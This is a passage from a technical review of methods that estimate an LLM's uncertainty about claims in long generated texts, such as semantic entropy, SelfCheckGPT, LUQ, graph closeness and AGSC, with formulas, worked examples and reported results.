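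Averaging over six questions gives a finer scale, with 85 possible scores. But it can't remove the error from small samples, which affects all six entropies in the same direction. Suppose the model would name Leeds in 70% of draws, Sheffield in 20% and Hull in 10%, and treat the original claim as one more draw. The true entropy is 0.80 nats. Four draws all agree 24% of the time, giving an estimated entropy of 0, and the average estimate over all possible sets of four is 0.53 nats.

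For large samples, the shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2n) nats, where n is the number of draws and r is the number of groups. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) restates this classical result. For three groups and four draws, the formula gives 0.25, which is close to the actual shortfall of just under 0.28 even though four draws is a small sample. Ten draws would reduce the shortfall to about 0.1. The shortfall also grows with the number of groups, so the method understates uncertainty most for questions to which the model has many possible answers.

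Even ten samples often miss some groups of answers, which makes the entropy estimate too low. McCabe and colleagues considered groups that follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. If there are more than four such groups, ten samples can be expected to miss at least one. The researchers also point out an error in the opposite direction. A judge that puts paraphrases in separate groups raises the estimate, possibly by more than the missed groups lower it. The looser matching rule reduces this second error, which may then offset less of the first.

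In the birthplace example, the ecological correction works well on average, raising the mean score from 0.53 to the true value of 0.80. It is less effective for any single question. When all four answers agree, which would happen in 24% of cases here, the score stays at 0. When the answers form two pairs, the score rises only from 0.69 to 0.74, because no answer appears exactly once and the estimated coverage is therefore complete. As a result, three matching answers and one different answer now score higher than an even split. When all four answers differ, the model appears most uncertain, but the estimated coverage is zero and the formula breaks down.

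McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, propose a correction that still works in that case. Let m be the missing mass, meaning the total probability of all the groups that the sample missed. Their program looks for a value of m that is consistent with itself:

m = Σ (1 − m)pᵢ [1 − (1 − m)pᵢ]ⁿ + m(1 − m/v)ⁿ

Here pᵢ is the observed share of group i, n is the number of samples and v estimates the number of unseen groups. Multiplying the observed shares by 1 − m leaves some probability for the unseen groups. The right-hand side is the total probability that a fresh sample of the same size is expected to miss. Its first term covers the observed groups and its second covers the unseen ones. The program uses the resulting m in the ecological formula in place of the older estimate. Four different answers then have an entropy of about 2.4 nats instead of 1.39 or no value. Four identical answers still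 have an entropy of 0.

McCabe and Huang tested the correction on 72 artificial distributions, drawing ten samples at a time. When there were more groups than samples and all groups were equally likely, the correction's typical error was 0.49 nats, compared with 1.39 for plain counting and 0.73 for the older correction. With ten groups or fewer, it reduced the error less, from 0.33 with plain counting to 0.25. They note that no estimator can be unbiased in general.

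Better entropy estimates helped less with finding wrong answers. In tests with five language models and six question sets, five corrected estimators, including SENECA, had a higher overall AUROC than plain counting. But their AUROCs differed by at most about 0.0006, and an estimate of the number of groups did better than any of them. McCabe and Huang explain that AUROC depends on how a method ranks the answers, so a more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily improve it. The tests used ten samples per question. With four, the choice of correction might matter more, because it can reverse the ranking of two common outcomes.

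### The test on GPT-4 biographies

Farquhar and colleagues tested their question method on FactualBio, a set of biographies that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. They chose the people at random from a collection of Wikipedia biographies, aiming for subjects with little detailed coverage elsewhere. The biographies averaged 442 characters and contained 150 claims in total. The researchers checked each claim by hand and found 45 wrong.

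The paper compares semantic entropy with two simpler methods that also need only the model's text. One shows the model the preceding text and the claim, and asks whether the claim is likely to be true. The other shows it a question, the newly generated answers and the original one, and asks whether the original answer is true. The program asks this ten times at temperature 1 and uses the share of "yes" replies as the confidence.

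Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the other two methods. It also left the most accurate set of claims when the researchers discarded fewer than 20% of them. When they discarded more, asking the model to judge its original answer against the new ones worked slightly better. A reader who wanted to remove most of the errors would have had to discard more than 20%, since 30% of the claims were wrong.

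This was a small test. With 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC of 0.75, for example, would have a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, or more if errors tend to cluster within a biography, as they do when the model mistakes one person for another. The test also used only one model, now several generations old. It is good evidence that the procedure could work on paragraphs, but it provides little evidence about how well the procedure works on current models.

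### Badly aimed questions

Farquhar and colleagues call writing well-targeted questions "the main source of errors in the procedure". The instructions to the model can conflict. A question about the library's opening year has to mention the library, which is a specific fact in the claim. If the question leaves the library out, it might become "What happened in the architect's career?", which has dozens of correct answers.

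Averaging makes such errors harder to see. Suppose the opening year of 1962 is a guess, but the model answers questions about the rest of the claim consistently. If only one of the six questions asks for the year, and its four answers all differ, that question has an entropy of 1.39 and the other five have 0, so the claim's average score is 0.23. An entirely correct claim gets the same score if five of its questions are clear and the sixth is so vague that all four answers differ. Taking the highest of the six entropies instead would catch the guessed year, but it would also flag every claim that has one vague question.

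Asking for very short answers can make the problem worse. If an architect designed several libraries, a full answer would list them all and probably entail the original claim. An answer of a few words is more likely to name just one, and the next answer may name another.

### Filling a gap in the sentence

*Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023), the source of the earlier example about Freeman, keeps the original wording and removes only the value. A small extraction model with 110 million parameters breaks each sentence into triples of subject, relation and object. The program leaves out the object, and the model that wrote the text writes one new sentence to fill the gap.

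In the Freeman example, ChatGPT first gave his date of birth as August 15, 1955, but gave the year as 1960 when it filled the gap. A judge, which can be the same model or another, explains whether the two sentences contradict each other and then answers yes or no. Here it answered yes.

The judge compares only two sentences at a time, so there is no entropy to estimate. The test also looks specifically for contradictions, and two sentences can differ in meaning without contradicting each other. A method that counts groups of meanings would treat two different medals as disagreement, although an architect could have won both. The contradiction test avoids this false alarm, but like claim-conditioned probability, it fails to detect when a model is guessing between the medals.

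Mündler and colleagues applied the method to 360 encyclopedic descriptions by four models. Each model described the same 30 subjects three times, and the subjects ranged from Homer Simpson to a Japanese army. The researchers labelled the sentence pairs by hand. ChatGPT was the judge in every row of the table. Precision is the share of pairs it flagged that people also considered contradictory, and recall is the share of human-labelled contradictions that it found.

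| Model that wrote the text | Sentences with a contradiction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 19.0% | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 74.4% | 83.2% |

The recall figures cover only cases where the second sentence contradicted the original. A false sentence that the model repeats without contradiction does not count as missed, so a recall of 83% doesn't mean that the method finds 83% of errors. A contradiction also doesn't always mean that the original sentence is wrong, since the new one may be false instead. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false.

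The choice of judge greatly affected recall. On ChatGPT's texts, GPT-4 had a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 82.1%, while Vicuna had a precision of 90.0% but a recall of only 25.1%. Mündler and colleagues inspected the cases Vicuna missed and found that its answers usually overlooked the conflicting information and gave made-up reasons why the sentences agreed.

Checking a text takes far more computation than writing it. ChatGPT's descriptions averaged 259 tokens, and detecting contradictions used about 20,000, or 79 times as many. Most of these tokens come from repeating the preceding text in every prompt, so the total grows roughly with the square of the text's length. At 2023 prices, checking one description cost about four US cents. Also revising the contradictory sentences raised the total to 90 times the original length and the cost to about five cents.

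### Too little constraint and too much

Mündler and colleagues also compared their gap prompt with three others, using ChatGPT. They counted how many sentences each prompt led the model to contradict:

| Prompt | Sentences contradicted |
|---|---|
| Continue the preceding text | 5.1% |
| Rephrase the original sentence | 0.2% |
| Write questions about the sentence, then answer them | 10.3% |
| Fill the gap in a triple | 17.7% |

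Continuation and rephrasing both did poorly, because continuation lets the model change the subject and rephrasing requires it to keep the same meaning. The gap prompt produced more than three times as many contradictions as continuation did with the same model. The model's uncertainty was presumably the same in both cases, so continuation missed most of it by letting the subject change.

The question prompt came second, which Mündler and colleagues attribute to its letting the model decide how much each question constrains the answer, whereas the triple fixes this in advance. The result supports the view of Farquhar and colleagues that the questions are the weak point. It doesn't directly measure their method, though, because they ask six questions per claim and look for any difference in meaning rather than for contradictions.

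The researchers had ChatGPT write the original descriptions at temperatures from 0 to 1, and always generated the new sentences at 0. At every setting, the judge flagged between 16.6% and 18.3% of the original sentences, and at least 79% of the flagged pairs were real contradictions. It flagged 17.4% even when both sentences were generated at temperature 0. Randomness in sampling can hardly explain that figure, because there is almost none at temperature 0.

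The contradictions must therefore come mostly from the change of prompt. A model may complete a sentence about Freeman's birth one way when writing a biography and another way when filling a gap in a triple. This is still a sign that the answer is arbitrary, since the form of the request should not affect a date of birth. But it isn't quite confabulation as used so far, where a new random draw is enough to change the claim. Questions change the prompt too, so the entropy of their answers also mixes the effects of a new random draw and a new request. Plain regeneration avoids this because the prefix stays the same.

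### When a question has several right answers

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* that questions become harder to write as claims become smaller. Their example is the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". An obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model could give a different correct answer each time and would then appear highly uncertain. Asking who worked as an actor is worse, because thousands of people did.

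A narrower question such as "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one right answer, but it contains the claim it is supposed to test. A model could agree every time without naming the profession on its own. Bouchard and colleagues suggest avoiding this dilemma by testing a larger claim, such as the sentence that lists all five professions. That sentence answers the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", whose only correct answer is the complete list.

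The question about her profession holds the aspect constant, but that aspect has several true values, and semantic entropy assumes that only one can be right. A complete list helps only if the model produces the same list each time, since leaving out one profession changes the meaning under a strict test. Under the looser test of Farquhar and colleagues, the shorter list would count as having the same meaning, because the full list entails it and the two do not contradict each other.

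Bouchard and colleagues tested claim questions on long answers from five models (two from the Gemini 2.5 family, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick). The prompts asked for either biographies or facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The researchers compared the sampled answers in five ways and reported the best for each model. The best method's AUROC was 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies and 0.56 to 0.59 on the other topics. Semantic entropy, one of the five, scored 0.59 to 0.63 on biographies and 0.54 to 0.57 on the other topics. On the scientific topics, these scores are only slightly better than guessing. Methods that compared the same claims with whole regenerated texts did clearly better.

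Results from questions about whole sentences gave some support to the explanation. On biographies, these questions scored higher than claim questions for all five models, at 0.65 to 0.69. On the other topics, they scored higher for only two of the five. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because each sentence had two questions and each claim had one. The sentence scores also measure how well a method finds sentences that contain an error, which is a different task from finding false claims.

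### Why the two tests disagree

Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 experiment had better results, and they point to its larger claims as a likely reason. The two experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Farquhar and colleagues | Bouchard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text per claim in biographies | about 10 words | about 4 words |
| Questions per claim | 6 | 1 |
| Answers per question | 3 | 6 |
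| Original claim included in the comparison | yes | no |
| Text shown when writing questions | up to the claim | the whole response |
| Models that wrote the texts | GPT-4 | five newer models |
| Source of the labels | people | Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Wikipedia |

The 2024 biographies had about seven claims each, while the 2026 ones were only a little longer but had more than 20, so each claim was much smaller. An example in the 2026 extraction prompt breaks one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims, including "Michael Collins is retired" and "Michael Collins was a test pilot". It is hard to write a question about either claim that has a single short answer and does not give it away.

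The 2026 design uses only one question per claim, so a bad question decides the claim's whole score, whereas in 2024 it counted for a sixth. The two designs need a similar number of prompts per biography. The 2024 design needs about 140, for seven claims at 20 prompts each, and the 2026 design needs about 160, for 23 claims at seven prompts each.

Leaving out the original claim could matter just as much. The 2026 score measures only whether the new answers agree with one another. If a biography names Hull and all six new answers are Leeds, the claim about Hull receives the highest possible confidence. The 2024 design would have given that question an entropy above 0. Such an error is probably a confabulation, because the model usually gives a different answer, and confabulations are what the method should catch.

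Some other explanations look less promising. Unclear claims can't account for much, since two of the 2026 researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found that only 13 needed more context to make sense. The labels can't explain why claim questions did worse than other methods in the same experiment, because every method used the same labels. Differences in the labels could still affect a comparison with the 2024 results.

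Bouchard and colleagues report that many claims they inspected were unsuitable for questions, but they do not say how many. They tested only atomic claims and whole sentences, and suggest that claims of an intermediate size might work better. It is therefore unclear how much of the low AUROC is due to small claims, asking a single question or omitting the original claim. The newer models may also make fewer errors of the kind that questions can reveal. An experiment could separate these causes by changing one feature at a time on the same texts. If larger claims do work better, they will make the warnings less precise, because a reader who sees a doubtful score for "comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer" will not know which of the five to check.

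## Regenerating the whole text and counting support for each claim

Questions that identify a claim without revealing it are hard to write. A program can instead send the model the original prompt again, perhaps ten times, and check each claim in the first text against all ten complete new texts. If the first text is a biography that gives Leeds as an architect's birthplace, and nine of the new biographies do too, the claim gets a score of 0.9.

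The prompt doesn't hint at which claim the program will check, so the model can't repeat a claim just because it appeared in the prompt. The model also writes each new text from the prompt alone, so unlike regenerated sentences, the new texts can't carry over a mistake from the first biography. However, the program can't control what the new texts cover, and some may not mention a birthplace.

### Splitting, scoring and combining

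Bouchard and colleagues divide methods of this kind into three steps. A program splits the first text into units, either sentences or atomic claims. It scores each unit by comparing it with the samples. Finally, it combines the scores if the user wants a single number for the text. Most of the methods score a unit by averaging over the samples:

c(s) = (1/m) Σ η(yⱼ, s)

Here s is the unit, y₁ to yₘ are the samples, and η is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well a sample agrees with the unit. In the simplest version, η is 1 if the sample entails the unit and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is the share of samples that support the unit. An automatic judge can also supply a probability of entailment, pₑ, and a probability of contradiction, p꜀, in which case η can be pₑ, 1 − p꜀ or pₑ / (pₑ + p꜀). The choice of formula matters most when a sample doesn't mention what the unit is about.

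Suppose a short biography makes three claims about an architect, and the model writes four new biographies:

| Claim | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Leeds | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.75 |
| She designed a town library | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.75 |
| She married in 1958 | yes | no | no | no | 0.25 |

A "no" means only that the sample doesn't support the claim. Sample 4 might name a different town or leave out her birthplace.

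Unlike the entropy of the samples, this score depends on the claims in the first text. If nine of ten samples give a woman's birthplace as Leeds and one gives it as Hull, a claim that she was born in Hull scores 0.1. With four samples, the score is rough. A claim that the model includes in only half of its texts has a 31% chance of scoring 0.75 or more.

### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence and tests five ways of comparing it with the samples. A higher score means the sentence is less consistent with the samples and therefore more doubtful.

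One version uses BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing numerical representations of their words. In each of the N samples, the program finds the sentence most similar to the original sentence r:

S = 1 − (1/N) Σ maxₖ B(r, sₖ)

Two sentences that differ only in a birth year are very similar by this measure, so it can easily miss a wrong date.

Another version uses multiple-choice questions. One model writes questions about the sentence, and a second model answers them by reading the first text and then each sample. The basic score is the share of samples that lead to a different answer, averaged over the questions. The full version also accounts for whether a text contains enough information to answer. Unlike Farquhar and colleagues' method, this one never puts the questions to the model that wrote the first text.

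The simplest version counts words. It pools the first text and all the samples, and scores a sentence by its rarest word:

S = max(−ln p(word))

p(word) is the word's share of the pool. If each of 21 texts has 185 words, a town name that appears once in every text scores 5.2, and one that appears once, in the first text only, scores 8.3. An accurate but unusual synonym that appears only once also scores 8.3.

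The last two versions use judges that compare a sentence with a whole sample. An entailment model gives raw scores zₑ for entailment and z꜀ for contradiction, and the program ignores the neutral label:

S = (1/N) Σ exp(z꜀) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z꜀))

Alternatively, the program prompts a language model to check whether each sample supports the sentence. It counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and any other answer as 0.5, then averages these scores over the samples.

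Manakul and his co-authors tested all five on 238 Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3 had written, mostly about people. Annotators labelled each of the 1,908 sentences, and the model wrote 20 samples for each passage at temperature 1. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that contain an error, averaged as the program flags more sentences. Random guessing scores 73%, because 73% of the sentences contained an error. The last column gives the correlation between a passage's average score and its human rating.

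| Method | Precision-recall area | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 93.4% | 0.78 |
| Entailment model as judge | 92.5% | 0.74 |
| Rarest word | 85.6% | 0.65 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.3% | 0.61 |
| BERTScore | 82.0% | 0.58 |
| GPT-3's probability for its least likely word | 87.5% | 0.58 |

These results are dated, because GPT-3 made far more errors than current models do. They still show how much the choice of comparison method matters, since every row except the last used the same samples. The three simpler methods were worse at finding false sentences than GPT-3's own token probabilities, which require no samples.

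Some of the success came from passages that GPT-3 had entirely invented. Manakul and colleagues also ran a harder test that excluded these passages and looked only for entirely false sentences. The best method's area was 53% on this test, compared with 30% for guessing. Reducing the number of samples from 20 to 4 lowered the passage correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76. Using the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples raised it from 0.78 to 0.86.

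### Sentences or claims as the unit

Annotators judged that 33% of the sentences in the GPT-3 passages were on topic but contained some false information. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that a single score can't separate the true part of such a sentence from the false part.

The architect's biography might have combined two of its claims in one sentence, "Born in Leeds, she married in 1958." Only sample 1 supports the whole sentence, so it would score 0.25, and a reader might doubt the birthplace as much as the marriage date. If the claims were scored separately, the birthplace would score 0.75 and the marriage date 0.25.

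The share of a text that counts as wrong also depends on whether claims or sentences are scored. When Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write biographies, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences. Even a perfect sentence-level detector would flag more than half of the sentences, including many true claims within them.

Smaller units also create problems. A language model has to extract the claims, and each one must make sense by itself. "It opened in 1962" can't be checked until the extractor replaces "it" with the name of the library. Claims can also depend on each other. If the architect never designed a library, the claim about its opening date is wrong too, but a program that scores claims separately ignores this connection.

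Some texts, such as mathematical solutions, hardly divide into separate claims. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) tested methods like SelfCheckGPT on GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from a mathematics competition. The methods were good at detecting wrong solutions, which was the easier task because 86% of the solutions contained errors, but they had difficulty recognising correct ones. Two solutions can share most of their steps and reach different answers, or take different routes to the same answer. In either case, agreement between individual sentences is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

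### LUQ and its variants

Comparing whole texts instead of sentences or claims doesn't work well for long answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, found that earlier similarity measures rated almost all pairs of long responses as highly similar. Two biographies of the same person share a name, a profession, a typical order of events and much of their vocabulary. A different birth year changes one word out of perhaps 250, so the texts look nearly identical even if every date is a guess. The strict two-way entailment test, by contrast, treats almost all long responses as different from each other.

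LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification) therefore compares each sentence s of a text with each other text r′:

P(entail | s, r′) = exp(zₑ) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z꜀))

The program averages this over the sentences of a text and over the other texts to get the text's confidence, C. It then treats every text in turn as the one under test, including the first, and averages again:

U = (1/(n + 1)) Σ (1 − C(rᵢ))

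In one example, the samples agree that Ramesses IV was the third pharaoh of Egypt's 20th dynasty but give different dates for his reign. Only the sentence about the dynasty scores well.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes LUQ as similar to SelfCheckGPT. LUQ measures entailment rather than contradiction because a sample that doesn't contradict a sentence may be irrelevant to it. But both formulas leave out the neutral label, so the probabilities of entailment and contradiction add up to 1, and LUQ's score for a single sentence is 1 minus SelfCheckGPT's. The main difference is LUQ's last average, which uses every text as the one under test and so makes many more comparisons from the same samples. As a result, U describes the prompt rather than the particular text a reader receives.

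There are two variants. LUQ-Atomic replaces sentences with atomic claims extracted by ChatGPT. LUQ-Pair keeps the sentences but compares each one with single sentences s′ of the other text, and takes the best match:

P(entail | s, r′) = max P(entail | s, s′)

Entailment models are more accurate on short passages, which is the reason for the change. However, if the original sentence gives both a birthplace and a birth year and the other text puts them in separate sentences, there may be no single sentence in that text that supports the whole original sentence.

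The main experiment, also now dated, used prompts for biographies of 500 people. FactScore measured the share of true claims in each first answer. The table gives the correlation between this share and the uncertainty score, where −1 would be perfect.

| Model | SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | LUQ | LUQ-Pair | LUQ-Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.53 | −0.60 | −0.61 | −0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.65 | −0.71 | −0.73 | −0.76 |
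| Yi 34B | −0.70 | −0.74 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Tulu 2 70B | −0.76 | −0.78 | −0.81 | −0.84 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.86 | −0.87 |
| Vicuna 33B | −0.67 | −0.72 | −0.73 | −0.76 |

LUQ-Atomic did best for every model, but the comparison may favour it. Zhang and colleagues point out that FactScore also uses ChatGPT to split texts into claims, so the method and the checker work with similar units.

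High correlations here also don't mean that the method can find the errors within a biography. The models were generally more accurate and less uncertain about well-known people. A score that only separated famous subjects from obscure ones would therefore correlate with accuracy, even if it gave every sentence of a biography the same value. The weaker result for GPT-4 fits this explanation, since GPT-4 declined to answer about a quarter of the prompts about rare subjects and its remaining answers varied less in accuracy.

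### Pooling the claims in a graph

SelfCheckGPT scores only what the first text contains. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, extracted claims from several samples and scored them all. They generated one response at temperature 0 and four at temperature 1. A language model split each response into claims and added a claim to the common list only if no claim already there entailed it. The list can depend on the order in which claims are added, because "born in Leeds" is left out if it comes after "born in Leeds in 1931", but both are kept if the shorter claim comes first.

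The program then builds a graph with two kinds of nodes, responses and claims. It draws a line between a response and a claim if the response entails the claim. The number of lines at a claim is its support count, so ordinary support scoring uses only a small part of the graph. Jiang and colleagues tried four other measures of how central a claim is, and the best was closeness. In a connected graph, this is

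C(v) = (|V| − 1) / Σ d(v, u)

where |V| is the number of nodes and d(v, u) is the number of lines on the shortest path from claim v to another node u. A claim scores highly if it is a short distance from everything else.

The three claims and four samples in the earlier table form a graph of seven nodes. The claim about Leeds is one step from samples 1, 2 and 3. It is two steps from each of the other claims, because it shares a sample with both, and three steps from sample 4. Repeating the count for the other claims gives:

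| Claim | Support score | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Leeds | 0.75 | 3×1 + 2×2 + 1×3 = 10 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| She designed a town library | 0.75 | 3×1 + 1×2 + 1×3 + 1×4 = 12 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| She married in 1958 | 0.25 | 1×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 + 1×4 + 1×5 = 18 | 6/18 = 0.33 |

Closeness breaks the tie between Leeds and the library in favor of Leeds, because Sample 1 mentions Leeds and the marriage but not the library. This puts Leeds closer to the marriage, but it doesn't make the birthplace any more likely to be right.

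A graph with dozens of claims can contain more useful information. Suppose two claims each appear in only one sample. One is in a biography that otherwise agrees with the rest, while the other is in a biography where the model apparently confused the architect with someone else. Their support counts are equal, but the second claim is further from most of the graph and gets a lower closeness score. Jiang and colleagues found that false claims tended to be further from other claims than true ones were. Some of that distance reflects lower support, so it isn't all new information.

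They tested closeness on biographies and on paragraphs about a wider range of subjects from a dataset called PopQA. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the claims using Wikipedia. These are the AUROCs, again from models that are now old:

| Texts and model | Support, 5 responses | Closeness, 5 responses | Support, 10 responses | Closeness, 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 0.835 | 0.892 | 0.852 | 0.898 |
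| Biographies, GPT-4 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.839 | 0.855 |
| Biographies, Llama 3 70B | 0.801 | 0.857 | 0.829 | 0.867 |
| PopQA, GPT-3.5 | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| PopQA, GPT-4 | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.800 |
| PopQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.735 | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.784 |

Closeness with five responses did better than support counts with ten in every row. This may be partly because support counts produce many ties, but a method that broke ties by adding the model's stated confidence in each claim still did worse than closeness in all 12 comparisons. On a third dataset, Natural Questions, closeness and support counts had almost the same AUROC, although the labels there were less reliable. Bouchard and colleagues later found hardly any difference between support scoring and the best graph measures on newer models.

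Pooling claims from the samples can also recover true ones that the first text left out. Jiang and her co-authors kept the claims with high scores and had a language model combine them into a new text. For 180 biographies by GPT-3.5, scoring claims by closeness yielded 70% more true claims than the best competing score when 95% of the claims had to be correct.

### One score for the whole text

Someone deciding whether to use a text at all may want a single score for it. Zhang and colleagues withheld the 15% of GPT-3.5's biographies with the highest uncertainty, which raised the average share of true claims from 68% to 75%. They also compared answers from three models and kept the least uncertain answer for each person. The selected answers averaged 53% true claims, compared with 47% for the best single model.

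The usual way to combine claim scores is to average them. For the architect's three claims, the average is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. The minimum is 0.25. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the product, is 0.52.

An average can hide a serious error in a long text. If 24 claims score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.96, the same as if all 25 claims had scored 0.96. Adding safe statements, such as "the architect designed buildings", also raises the average without making the doubtful claims more reliable.

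The minimum shows how weak the worst claim is, but it gives the same result for a text with one doubtful claim as for a text full of them. It also penalises length. If each true claim has a 5% chance of a low score because of unlucky sampling, a text of 25 true claims has a 72% chance of containing at least one low score. The geometric mean uses every claim's score, but it falls to 0 if a single claim has no support.

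Bouchard and colleagues compared these options by correlating each combined score with the share of correct units in the text. The plain average did best overall. The geometric mean and an average weighted by rank each beat it in about a fifth of cases, while using the minimum lowered the correlation by an average of 0.10 to 0.17. This test suits the average, because the share of correct units is itself an average. They still consider the minimum useful where one unsupported claim could do harm, as in medical instructions.

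### AGSC

Averaging also gives a closing remark as much weight as a date of birth. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, tried to reduce the influence of unimportant sentences while avoiding the cost of splitting every sentence into claims. Their method (the name stands for adaptive granularity and semantic clustering) compares each sentence of the first text with four other samples and averages the judge's probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral. If neutral isn't the most probable label, the sentence stays whole. If it is, the program calculates the gap between the other two:

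Δ = |P(entail) − P(contradict)|

A gap above 0.1 means that the program splits the sentence into atomic claims. Otherwise, it leaves the sentence out of the score.

The program applied the rule to two sentences about the film *Black Swan*. The first said that Darren Aronofsky directed the film and co-wrote it with Mark Heyman, but another sample listed Heyman among the writers and left out Aronofsky. The gap was large, so the program split the sentence into three claims and found support for all but Aronofsky's writing credit. It skipped the second sentence, which summed up the film as a dark exploration of perfection.

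Next, the program groups the units by topic. Each unit can belong partly to several topics, and its shares γ add up to 1. A topic's mass Mₖ is the sum of the shares that the first text's units have in it. Its uncertainty Uₖ is the average uncertainty of those units, weighted by their shares. The final score weights each topic by its mass:

U = Σₖ (Mₖ / M) Uₖ, where Uₖ = (1/Mₖ) Σₕ γₕₖ U(h)

Here h is a unit and M is the total mass. Substituting the second formula into the first cancels Mₖ. Because each unit's shares add up to 1, what remains is

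U = (1/M) Σₕ U(h)

M is the number of units, so this is the plain average. The published formulas give the same score however the program groups the units.

The reported results don't fit this. With texts by GPT-4.1 mini, removing the topic groups weakened the correlation with accuracy from −0.71 to −0.68 on biographies, and from −0.37 to −0.20 on LongFact, a set of prompts about 38 topics. The program that produced these results may do something the formulas omit, because one worked example in the paper compares a sentence mainly with sentences on the same topic, while the formulas compare it with whole samples. Until it is clear what the program does, the results are weak evidence for weighting by topic.

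The evidence for choosing the unit sentence by sentence is better. Without this step, the correlation on the biographies weakened to −0.51. LUQ-Atomic reached −0.57 on the same texts, but Luo and colleagues report that their full method took about 60% less time. The advantage was much smaller for Llama 3 70B, at −0.34 against −0.32 for ordinary LUQ, and on LongFact that model did slightly better with LUQ-Pair.

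The rule for skipping sentences can also remove sentences that a reader should doubt. Suppose the average probabilities for a sentence are 0.30 for entailment, 0.28 for contradiction and 0.42 for neutral. The samples disagree about the sentence, but the program skips it because the gap between entailment and contradiction is only 0.02. The program can also skip a detail that the model invented only in the first text. No other sample mentions the detail, so the judge labels it neutral with a small gap, as with the closing remark about *Black Swan*.

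## When other samples leave a claim out

AGSC skips some sentences that the samples don't address, treating the omission as no evidence either way. Other methods count an omission against a claim, and some count it in the claim's favour. The choice matters because whole texts, like regenerated sentences, differ in the aspects they cover.

### One claim, three scores

Suppose a model writes a biography stating that an architect trained in Sheffield, then writes ten more biographies of her. Four also give Sheffield, one gives Leeds and five don't mention her training. If only supporting samples count towards the score, the claim scores 4/10, or 0.4. It scores 4/5, or 0.8, if silent samples are excluded, and 9/10, or 0.9, if only contradicting samples count against it. A user who discards every claim below 0.5 would discard this one only under the first rule.

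All three rules fit one formula. Let s, c and n be the numbers of supporting, contradicting and silent samples, and let w be the credit that each silent sample earns:

score = (s + wn) / (s + c + n)

The first rule sets w to 0 and the last sets it to 1. Ignoring silent samples also implies a value for w, s/(s + c), which is 0.8 here. In effect, this assumes that the silent samples would have split between Sheffield and Leeds in the same proportion as the others.

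Half of the samples cover the architect's training (the aspect), and 80% of those give Sheffield (the value). The score of 0.4 is the product of these two proportions, while 0.8 describes the value alone. Farquhar and colleagues rejected plain sentence regeneration because it mixed doubt about what to mention with doubt about the facts. By the same reasoning, 0.8 should be the better guide to whether she trained in Sheffield.

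*Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) argues more generally against treating variation among samples as a sign of uncertainty. Replies to an open-ended prompt can differ in meaning and all be valid. For example, one reply to "What is a date?" might describe a fruit and another a day in the calendar. The paper therefore measures the share of samples that a judge considers adequate, however much they differ. This argument doesn't show that variation is usually harmless. Claims that other samples leave out could still be wrong more often than claims they repeat.

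### GEN-BINARY and GEN-MULTI

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tests the first two rules against each other. GEN-BINARY counts silence as doubt, and GEN-MULTI ignores it:

GEN-BINARY = |Kₛ| / |K|

GEN-MULTI = |Kₛ| / (|Kₛ| + |K꜀|)

K is the set of all samples, Kₛ is the subset that supports the claim, and K꜀ is the subset that conflicts with it. In GEN-BINARY, a language model answers yes or no to whether a sample supports the claim. In GEN-MULTI, it chooses "supported", "refuted" or "not mentioned".

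The main comparison used three small open models, with 20 samples for each prompt. The prompts asked for biographies, answers to LongFact questions, or descriptions of things that people had asked chatbots about (the WildHallu dataset). GPT-4o labelled the claims using Wikipedia and Google Search. Each cell gives the AUROC of GEN-BINARY, then that of GEN-MULTI.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
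|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.83, 0.64 | 0.77, 0.59 | 0.82, 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.62 | 0.81, 0.64 |
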